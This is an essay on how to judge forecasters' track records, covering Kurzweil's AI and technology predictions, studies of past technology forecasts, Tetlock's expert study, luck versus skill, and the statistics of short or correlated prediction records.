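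Armstrong nevertheless told his volunteers not to penalise trivial claims, to guard against hindsight bias. Records from the time sometimes show that a claim was easier than it looks. Kurzweil's admirers often cite his 1990 prediction that portable computers would become gateways to international networks of libraries and databases. Rennie points out that the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

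The best solution is to keep easy claims in the record and compare the whole record with a reference forecast. Suppose someone makes 15 easy claims, all of which come true, and 5 bold claims, one of which comes true. They were right 80% of the time, but a reference forecast that existing trends would continue and the bold changes would not happen would have been right 95% of the time.

Linked claims can distort a score in either direction. In the 2020 grading, the volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, and all five concerned virtual reality or convincing artificial presence. Kurzweil made one large mistake about how fast that technology would develop, and it counted as at least five misses.

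Graders cannot settle some claims. Armstrong's first volunteers could not decide on slightly more than 10% of the statements. Dropping vague claims lets forecasters be vague without losing anything, though it seems fair because nobody can show that the claims failed. Counting them as misses removes the advantage of being vague but may be unjust to someone who was writing for a general audience. A grader who drops them should at least publish how many there were.

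A prediction that something will happen by the end of 2030 can come true in 2026, but it cannot fail until 2031. Anyone who counts the early successes and leaves out the claims that are still open will make the forecaster look too good. Graders can avoid this by waiting for the deadline and then scoring all the claims that share it.

### Who should do the grading

Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant and may know the technology better than their critics, but they also have the most to gain from a high score. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, writes that he, his colleagues and the editor Ed Cornish were about 67% accurate. He judged that 49 of 100 forecasts published by two other futurists in 1967 had clearly come true by 2000, while a panel of eight reviewers had put the figure at about 40%. Self-grading is not always generous, though, and the programmer Steve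 Yegge marked down his old predictions because he thought readers had been too kind to them.

Independent graders have less reason to be biased, but they still disagree. Armstrong's two groups had nearly the same instructions but scored Kurzweil at 42% and 30%. Some of that gap may be because the Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to grade. Ideally, two or more people would grade every claim separately and publish their disagreements along with the average.

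### Kurzweil's date for human-level AI

The prediction Kurzweil is now best known for is still unresolved. In 1999 he forecast artificial general intelligence for 2029 (Orf, 2026, *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*), and he still stands by it, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). He has kept this date for 27 years, although he has changed his date for defeating ageing.

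Kurzweil's forecast once looked eccentric, but many others now expect much the same. The computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor bet against him on the Turing test in 2002, with $20,000 at stake for charity, and in 2010 Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the timeline highly unrealistic. Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, which is almost the same date. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, asking how the bet would end. In October 2025, 525 forecasters there put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%.

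Others still disagree. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away, and republishes his sceptical 2005 review of Kurzweil. These people are partly talking about different things, since a machine could win the bet without being AGI in Hassabis's sense, let alone superhuman. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the rules he agreed with Kapor, so the bet should be easier to settle than a claim about computers in jewellery.

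Until then the prediction belongs in the record as unresolved. If it comes true, it will count as a minority view that proved right, but his misses for 2009 and 2019 will still count against him.

### A record with published rules

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of AI research and business, shows that a forecaster can avoid much argument by setting the rules beforehand. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade in the following edition. They never edit the original wording and publish a reason for every verdict.

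From 2018 to 2025 they made 69 predictions that they have since graded, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting only full hits gives a score of 48%. Half credit for partial hits raises it to 57%, and full credit raises it to 67%. The choice of rule matters most for the predictions made in 2025, which included two hits and five partial hits. Those score 20% if only full hits count and 45% with half credit for partial hits.

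The authors count a prediction that comes true late as a miss. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked it a miss a year later and didn't change the mark after chips became central to US export controls in 2022. Kurzweil would probably have called the prediction essentially correct.

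Kurzweil's score of 86%, against 48% for the State of AI Report, does not show that he is the better forecaster. The State of AI Report predicted specific events within a year, while many of Kurzweil's claims described broad trends, and the graders followed different rules. Differences between the report's yearly scores also mean little. With half credit, they ranged from 44% to 75%, but chance alone would produce swings that large with six to ten predictions a year.

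The record has weaknesses of its own. The authors grade themselves, as they admit, and they give no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. They argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. That is plausible, but to measure how much better they have done than an informed outsider, we would need a probability from each for every prediction.

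### Fame and accuracy among political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked for probabilities in the best-known study of expert forecasting. Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe it in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). About 280 volunteers whose work involved political or economic forecasting, including economists, intelligence analysts and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions. A typical question asked whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. A review quoted in *The Limits of Expertise* puts the total at 82,361 forecasts, probably because many questions had three possible answers and each answer needed its own probability.

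The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Style of thinking mattered more than qualifications or access to secret information. The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, did worse than chance. Those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds mid-argument, did better than chance and sometimes beat the simple rule.

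In his 2005 book on the study, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock also reported that experts in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. This is probably because the media favor hedgehogs, who were far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, suggests that audiences like pundits who are easy to understand and classify. If so, the media choose experts partly for a habit that makes their forecasts worse.

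This is a correlation within one group of professionals, and it does not make obscure experts good forecasters. Listeners can also partly correct for overconfidence, for example by treating a famous expert's 95% as 80%. The very famous may also have declined to take part. Tetlock had to promise his volunteers anonymity, and he and Gardner think a star columnist has little to gain from a public test, since even a good score would fall short of what admirers expect.

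The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Tackling Tetlock* that by leaving out questions experts would have found "dumb", Tetlock excluded the subjects on which experts agree and are usually right. Writing for Econlib (2007), he adds that sorting the possible answers into sensible categories made random guessing look better than it is. In the one major comparison with non-experts, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than both the experts and chance. The study is therefore a poor reason to ignore expertise, though it does give fairly good grounds for not treating airtime as a sign of accuracy.

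It is unclear how far this applies to technology. Tetlock's experts mostly answered questions about politics and economics, where a single protest or election can change the outcome, and trends in computing may be easier to extrapolate. But Luu found a similar pattern among futurists. Those who explained everything by one or two big ideas generally did badly, while those who knew a subject in detail did better.

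## How often bold predictions about technology have come true

Hardly anyone recorded rival forecasts or probabilities for old predictions about technology, so the usual benchmark for judging them is how often similar predictions by other people came true. Researchers have estimated this rate since at least the 1970s, and their results range from 14% to 76%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they accepted as a prediction and what they counted as a success.

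### Checking old forecasts in bulk

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved a forecaster's accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change, perhaps because people seldom make them unless a change is already in sight. Forecasters were also significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself.

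The best-known list of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list in a 2002 paper. They rated each item from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had materialised) through 3 (not happened yet) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% passed. This rule is a little lenient, because an item would pass if four experts gave it a 1 and the other four said it had not happened yet.

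About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields, according to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The judges rated cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst.

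Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They would also bet on a shorter list of "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably gave the main hundred more than 83% each. If they gave each one 90% and 45% came true, they were twice as confident as they should have been, and their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every item 50%. Muehlhauser thinks this is the most likely reading, although Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

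### Right about whether, wrong about when

Albright's judges looked only at whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. Fye and colleagues also graded the timing in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), which grew out of an analysis of 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer-range forecasts.

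Forecasts based on quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate. Forecasts based on expert opinion included the largest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. If that is right, an eminent scientist's belief that AGI is possible deserves more weight than the scientist's prediction of the year it will arrive.

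*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by one of Fye's co-authors, applied the 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more in 16 documents about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Of the 435 forecasts Mullins could verify, 152 (35%) succeeded. The rate for technology was similar, at 47 out of 128 (37%). This time, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts (36% against 34%). The rule may explain part of this, since it gives a thirty-year forecast a window 18 years wide. But the same rule produced the 14%, so the choice of documents must matter a great deal. A NASA report that extended measured trends got 19 of 28 forecasts right, while a 1964 survey of experts by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, got 11 of 61.

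Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for expert opinion, which succeeded 17% of the time in this comparison. The statistical test didn't show that experts were worse than guessing, but it couldn't have shown that any method was better.

Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This doesn't rule out the idea that technologists are habitually too optimistic, because the timing analysis could include only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. A prediction of something that still hasn't arrived has no measurable error in years, so the most over-optimistic forecasts were left out of the average.

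### The highest score

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, chose five works from the 1990s that described the military technology of 2020, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They took 81 statements from these works, leaving out any that were too vague to assess. Ten senior army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit for predictions that were partly right. The average grade was 0.76, or 76%. Statements about information, such as sensing, command and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

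These forecasters may have been unusually good, but they also faced an easier test. A technology counted if, by 2020, any country had a working system that had passed its trials, had put one on sale or was using one experimentally, even if it wasn't widely adopted. A technology that arrived early also counted, whereas under the 30% rule arriving early could turn a hit into a miss. One of the 81 statements was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, and the US Air Force already had such a missile when the forecast appeared in 1996. Kott and Perconti had good reason for their standard, since armies often don't field a weapon until they need it. But it measures whether a technology is possible, while most famous predictions about technology are also claims that it will spread.

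Kott and Perconti also point out that they did not count important technologies the forecasters failed to mention, a gap they found throughout this kind of research. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor inventions but missed the internet would therefore get a perfect score.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Studies of documents show how well a type of forecast performs, but a listener usually wants to judge a person. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of three individuals. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history. Critics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future, and that he should not judge by those who became famous for being right. He therefore picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and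 Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, who were famous for entertaining stories rather than accurate forecasts.

Arb Research, a small consultancy, collected about a third of the three men's non-fiction and extracted every prediction it could find. Contractors graded each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for "prescient, no trend to go off". Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table gives Karnofsky's figures for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, with percentages that exclude the in-between grades.

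| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| About what technology could do | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Difficult (4 or 5) | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw people doing business from Bali as easily as from London, but he also imagined huge factories using fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before 2000. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that we would probably still be looking for a cure.

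Together, the three got 44% of all their predictions right and 40% of the difficult ones. Difficulty made surprisingly little difference. Hindsight may have made some of the correct predictions look harder than they were, because the graders knew the outcomes when they rated difficulty, and people normally call a prediction "prescient" only if it came true.

### Professional futurists

Luu, who gave Kurzweil 7% by reading his predictions literally, applied the same standard to other people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu graded. Patrick Dixon, a British business speaker, scored 10% for *Futurewise*, published in 1998. Luu found only a few gradable predictions by Buckminster Fuller and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, and practically none were right. O'Neill had expected many space colonies by about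 2010. The predictions of Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, were mostly too vague to score.

For comparison, Luu added some people remembered as good predictors, while admitting that choosing them from memory could introduce bias. Steve Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote memos in the 1990s that gave few dates but described the coming importance of the internet accurately and in detail. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, largely by betting against other people's wild claims. This is useful and shows good judgement about which claims are wild, but it doesn't require foreseeing any major invention.

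Pessimists and sceptics can fail in the same ways. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and a later edition changed this to the 1970s and 1980s. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, said the iPhone had no chance of winning any significant market share. Luu looked only briefly at the pessimists, but saw no sign that they had been more accurate than the optimists.

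### "Fine" or poor?

Karnofsky concluded that the science fiction writers' record was "fine", or at worst mediocre, and he was inclined to say much the same of Kurzweil's. Luu thinks he reached this verdict by repeatedly rounding up, for example by leaving out near misses instead of counting them as misses. If near misses and ambiguous cases all count as failures, the three writers' combined score falls from 44% to 37%. Luu also found statements marked as right that could hardly have been wrong, such as one that computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity, and others that merely expected an existing trend to continue. Arb changed some grades after publication. It had marked as right Heinlein's prediction that an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent, but agreed to change this to ambiguous after a reader objected.

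Even so, Luu accepts that the three writers did considerably better than the futurists on the Wikipedia list. This is partly because the writers' predictions were mostly undated and so had longer to come true, whereas Kurzweil and Dixon named particular years only ten or twenty years off. The futurists had also become famous for predicting, and that kind of fame may depend more on boldness than accuracy. Karnofsky's sample may not be entirely free of selection bias either. Science fiction that soon looks ridiculous is less likely to become a classic, and Asimov was often asked for his views on the future.

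Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what the record implies for AI. Karnofsky expects current forecasts of transformative AI to be better than the writers' casual guesses, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, surveyed experts and stated probabilities. Luu replies that stating a probability doesn't help if it rests on a guess. In one model Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing would become after 2025, and Luu saw little evidence for the figure the model used.

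Karnofsky and Luu are each right about a different question. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and a record of 37% or 44% on claims that were often far from obvious shows that they can. He deliberately didn't ask how confident the writers were. For someone deciding whether to believe a celebrated futurist's detailed timetable, Luu's study is the relevant one, and it found a bad record. Luu's percentages are probably too low as a general base rate because Luu read the claims so literally, and Arb's are probably too high for forecasters who name a year.

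### What the founders of AI expected

The founders of AI are an obvious comparison for the people who lead the field now. One of them, Herbert Simon, wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, also records his 1957 statement that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That prediction came true, but only after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

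Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Both predictions were much too early. Minsky later maintained that the magazine had misquoted him, so his book is more reliable evidence of what he predicted.

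The British mathematician I. J. Good was more careful than Simon. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong too, but if his words meant 55%, the miss adds 0.30 to his Brier total, compared with 0.81 for Simon if "will" meant 90%.

These failures show that a person can know more about AI than almost anyone alive and still be wrong by decades, but they don't show how often that happens. They come from lists made to collect mistakes, just as admirers' lists collect successes, and nobody has compiled everything the founders predicted. Simon and Minsky also belonged to the same small circle and shared its early enthusiasm, so their failures are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser considered the common view that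 AI has repeatedly been over-hyped and asked whether people should adjust today's forecasts to correct for past patterns. Making that adjustment would require a fuller record than a few notorious quotations.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked at a wider collection of AI predictions. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which agrees with Wise's finding about expertise. This pattern also makes an eventual success harder to interpret. If people in every decade say that AI is twenty years away, those who say it twenty years before AI arrives will be right even if they knew nothing the others didn't.

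### Why these studies support only limited conclusions

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined how far a foundation could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He searched for studies of past forecasts and commissioned the one by Mullins. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

Many of the forecasts are too imprecise to grade. The experts RAND surveyed in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. They also expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which might mean one universal vaccine or wide use of several ordinary ones. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the count depends on how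 city boundaries are drawn, and Mullins's team found no figures for that exact year.

Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and there is usually no reference forecast from the same year. Researchers can sometimes compare forecasts with random guessing instead. Tetlock could do this because his questions had fixed sets of answers, but "human hibernation by 2000" has no natural set of alternatives. Muehlhauser did not find Fye and Mullins's random-guess rates convincing. The 21% rate, for example, depends on the assumption that each event would happen within a 59-year period, but many predicted inventions never happen.

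Forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, since nobody seems to have planned to check even the most prominent forecasts. No one assigned forecasters to methods at random, so a method may look good only because people used it on easier questions. NASA's measured trends scored 68% and RAND's survey of experts scored 18%, but the two concerned different things, so the scores don't show that NASA's method would have improved RAND's forecasts.

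Finally, even a well-designed study may not apply to the case at hand. Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but most questions in his later tournament closed within six months. Muehlhauser found it hopeful that the best forecasters were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead, which is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods. However, predictions made twenty years ahead are far outside the range of that evidence.

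### Matching claims before comparing people

A base rate is useful only if it comes from claims like the ones being judged. Suppose two equally skilled people each made 20 predictions about military technology in the 1990s. One made 16 about information and 4 about physical weapons, and the other did the reverse. At Kott and Perconti's average grades, the first would expect to score 83% and the second 69%. The 14-point gap would come entirely from their choice of subject.

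Success rates also vary with how bold a prediction is and how far ahead it looks. Heinlein scored 32% overall but only 6% on the predictions that Arb considered difficult, so someone who saw only the first figure would overrate him as a guide to radical change. In Fye's data, the success rate fell from about 38% for predictions within ten years to 14% for those further ahead. An evaluator should therefore sort a person's predictions by field, by distance in time, and by whether they continue an existing trend or break with it, then compare each group with the success rate for the most similar predictions available. The evaluator should also group predictions about a technology's effects separately, because Wise found them less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

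For a specific, dated claim about a technology ten or more years away, the studies suggest a starting estimate of 15% to 45% for the chance that it comes true. The lower end suits claims that need a break with existing trends or name a narrow range of years. The estimate should be lower still for a detailed vision with many parts, like those Luu graded, if every part has to come true. These figures are rough, and a poll of informed people from the year of the prediction would be a better guide where one exists.

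An evaluator should match a sceptic's claims in the same way, by comparing the sceptic with others who would also have rejected the predictions. Most bold predictions fail, so a person who rejects all of them will usually be right.

### Computing and its long trend

Forecasts about computing seem to be an exception to this poor record. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts were right, and Kott and Perconti found a similar advantage for information technology. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they found nothing in their data to explain the difference. An AI forecaster might reasonably want to be judged by computing's record.

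Albright's explanation was that computers and communications had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. It continued for decades, largely because engineers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. If that explanation is right, many of the successful predictions depended on the same trend. Suppose ten predictions will all come true if chips keep getting cheaper and all fail if they don't. If there is a 70% chance that chips keep getting cheaper, the chance of getting all ten right is also 70%. If the predictions were independent, each with a 70% chance, it would be less than 3%. Someone with ten such hits has therefore made little more than one good prediction. Similarly, three studies that each find computing easier to forecast may all reflect the same run of progress.

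Extending a trend still takes some judgement, because a small error in the rate soon produces a large error in the forecast. Something that doubles every two years increases about 90,000-fold between 1967 and 2000, but only about 2,000-fold if it doubles every three years. Trends also end. Luu notes that around 2000, futurists were still predicting ever faster growth in computer performance when engineering students were already learning why it would soon slow down.

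Forecasters can be right about a trend and still be wrong about what people will do with the technology. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that by 2005 homes would have a great many of them. The price did fall, but people bought mobile phones and broadband instead. Kurzweil's failed predictions about virtual reality were similar, since they were about what faster computers would lead to.

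A predicted date for AGI combines both kinds of claim. Predicting how much computing power developers will have in five years is partly a matter of extending a trend, and the 80% may be a fair reference for that. Simon and Minsky were wrong about what machines would be able to do with the power, and computing's good record gives much less reason to trust predictions of that kind.

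## How much success chance alone would produce

A person can beat the usual success rate for similar predictions by luck, and somebody nearly always will if enough people try. Suppose 1,000 commentators each make five even-odds calls at random. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about 31 will have perfect records. Another 156 or so will get four out of five right. If the 31 then make five more random calls each, on average one of them will get all ten right.

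After a market crash or a technical breakthrough, journalists look for people who predicted it. These 31 gladly mention their records, while most of the other 969 don't bring up theirs. Readers then learn about someone who has been right five times in a row, but cannot tell how many others tried. Though the press doesn't mean to mislead anyone, this selection effect makes foresight look more common than it is.

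A guesser has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five calls right, but people easily mistake this for the chance that someone with five correct calls is a guesser. By Bayes' rule, the chance that such a person is a guesser also depends on how common skill is. If 20 of the 1,000 commentators are skilled and make the right call 70% of the time, only about one perfect record in ten belongs to a skilled person. That proportion would be the same among 100,000 commentators if the same share were skilled. But a larger field produces longer lucky streaks, and about 98 of 100,000 guessers would get ten out of ten.

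### True examples, false conclusions

Knowing that someone has selected the examples does little to stop people being misled by them. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) showed this in a preregistered experiment with 1,317 people recruited online. One group saw five "unicorns" (start-ups valued at over a billion dollars), each with a founder who had graduated from college. These were Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp. A second group saw the same companies with co-founders who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout had founded a unicorn, and received a $1 bonus if the person they chose had done so.

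Of those who had seen only graduates, 87% bet on the graduate's company, compared with 32% of those who had seen only dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. Yet all the participants who saw examples had acknowledged that the researchers chose the examples for the founders' education, and they knew that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database. Most were at least "fairly confident" in their bets, and many gave reasons, such as that graduates are persistent or that dropouts are creative.

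The 55 points may exaggerate how far people's beliefs moved, because a choice between two options can turn a slight change of mind into a complete switch. Still, the two groups' average answers were far apart, at −21 and 45 on a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate). The stakes were small, and people might think harder with their savings at risk. On the other hand, most published success stories come with a persuasive narrative and no such warning.

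Writers of success stories leave out failures and then choose successes that share some feature. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population in which 6 of 17 successful people have a feature that is even more common among those who failed. A writer who picks five of the successful people, four of them with the feature, can make the feature seem to cause success. A book about visionaries who ignored the experts could mislead in the same way even if everything in it were true.

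Examples of successful people alone can still show whether a feature predicts success, if the examples are representative and the reader knows how common the feature is among everyone who tried. The feature predicts success if it is more common among the successful people than in that whole group. Someone who hears that experts once ridiculed most of today's celebrated AI forecasters would need to know what proportion of all AI forecasters the experts ridiculed.

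### How long a record has to be

Someone who is right 60% of the time on even-odds questions has a useful advantage over a coin, but it takes a long record to show it. A common statistical test sets a pass mark that a coin would reach only 5% of the time. For the person to have an 80% chance of reaching it, which statisticians call 80% power, the number of independent predictions has to be roughly:

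n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 150

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single coin toss and a single prediction by the person, and the denominator is the person's advantage. To pass, the person would need about 86 correct predictions out of 150. The total number of predictions required falls quickly as the advantage grows.

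| How often the person is right | Independent predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 80% | about 15 |

Few public figures have made 150 checkable predictions. The State of AI Report, with 69 graded predictions in eight years, would take about 17 years to reach that number at the same pace. Bold predictions can distinguish skill from luck in fewer attempts because guessers seldom get them right. Between 20 and 25 are enough to distinguish someone who is right 30% of the time from a guesser who is right at a base rate of 10%. But the evaluator has to know the base rate fairly accurately, and nobody knows it that well for most predictions about technology.

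Failing the test is weak evidence that a person lacks skill. With only 20 predictions, someone who is right 60% of the time in the long run would pass about one time in eight. Most pundits' records are too short to show whether they have skill.

Passing can also be weak evidence of skill if the evaluator picked the person because of their record. About 50 of the 1,000 guessers would pass a 5% test. The evaluator would have to require about 15 correct even-odds calls in a row to have less than a 5% chance that any of them passes. With a test that strict, someone who is right 60% of the time would need more than 550 predictions, instead of 150, to have an 80% chance of passing.

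### Many hits from one idea

All these numbers assume that the predictions are independent, which the computing forecasts that relied on ever cheaper chips were not. If every pair of predictions has the same correlation ρ, the effective number of predictions, or how many independent ones they are worth, is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is 0 if one prediction's success is unrelated to another's, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The formula comes from the variance of a hit rate, which measures how much luck affects it. For n independent predictions, each with probability p of coming true, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as dividing n by that factor.

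With a correlation of 0.5, 20 predictions are equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent ones. Making more predictions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is two. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits the effective number to ten, so no quantity of such predictions could be equivalent to 150 independent ones.

Many correct predictions can therefore follow from one thesis, such as "computing keeps getting cheaper", and together they deserve little more credit than one. If the five predictions made by each of our 1,000 guessers had all depended on the same question, about 500 guessers would have perfect records, rather than 31.

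Pessimists can make several correct predictions in the same way. A critic who believes AI is a financial bubble, and so predicts bankruptcies, layoffs and falling share prices, has made little more than one prediction.

Nobody can measure ρ precisely for one person, but an evaluator can group the predictions by the thesis behind them. Suppose 20 predictions come from four unrelated theses, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. Each group is worth about 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent predictions, and the whole record is worth nearly seven. Being right about several unrelated theses is therefore much better evidence of skill than being right 20 times about one.

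### What the test shows about fund managers

A fund manager's record can also be too short to judge. Analysts often summarise it with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019) explains that the evidence for skill grows with this ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of periods. If returns are independent from year to year, a manager with a true annual ratio of 0.5 would need about 25 years to have an 80% chance of passing the 5% test.

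Researchers can learn more by studying thousands of managers together. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, examined 3,156 American funds that picked their own shares between 1984 and 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, its average return above that of a comparable mix of passive investments. They then subtracted that alpha from the fund's monthly returns, which created a history in which no fund had any alpha. From this history they drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again. They did this 10,000 times to see what range of results luck alone would produce.

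Each run used the same months for all the funds, so the simulations preserved the funds' tendency to do well or badly together. The table shows some of the results. The scores are alphas divided by their margins of error, which keeps short or erratic records from dominating the extremes.

| Rank among the funds | Luck alone | Actual, after costs | Actual, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (poor) | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
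| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th percentile (good) | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After costs, a fund at the 95th percentile did slightly worse than expected from luck alone, and the actual results matched the simulated ones only around the top 1%. The comparison is demanding because a manager needs enough skill to earn back the fees just to reach an alpha of zero after costs, and most evidently lacked it. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, Fama and French expect cheap index funds to do about as well as a portfolio of the top 3% of active funds.

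Before costs, the results show more evidence of skill, because the best funds did better than luck would predict and the worst did worse. The economist John Cochrane explains in notes on the study that if average returns differ between funds by more than luck can account for, some of the difference must be skill. Sports analysts use the same method when they subtract the variance expected from luck from the variance in results. Fama and French estimated that true alphas before costs have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that estimate, about one fund in six has an alpha above 1.25%, and about one in forty has an alpha above 2.5%.

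Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that this test often misses real skill. They simulated five-year records in which 5% of the funds were truly skilled. The test detected that skill at most 15% of the time, and leaving out funds with incomplete records raised this to only 22%. An earlier method, from Kosowski and colleagues (2006), detected skill more often but also found it where none existed. Over a longer period, its false alarm rate was about 40% instead of the intended 10%, partly because it simulated each fund separately and so ignored the tendency of funds to rise and fall together.

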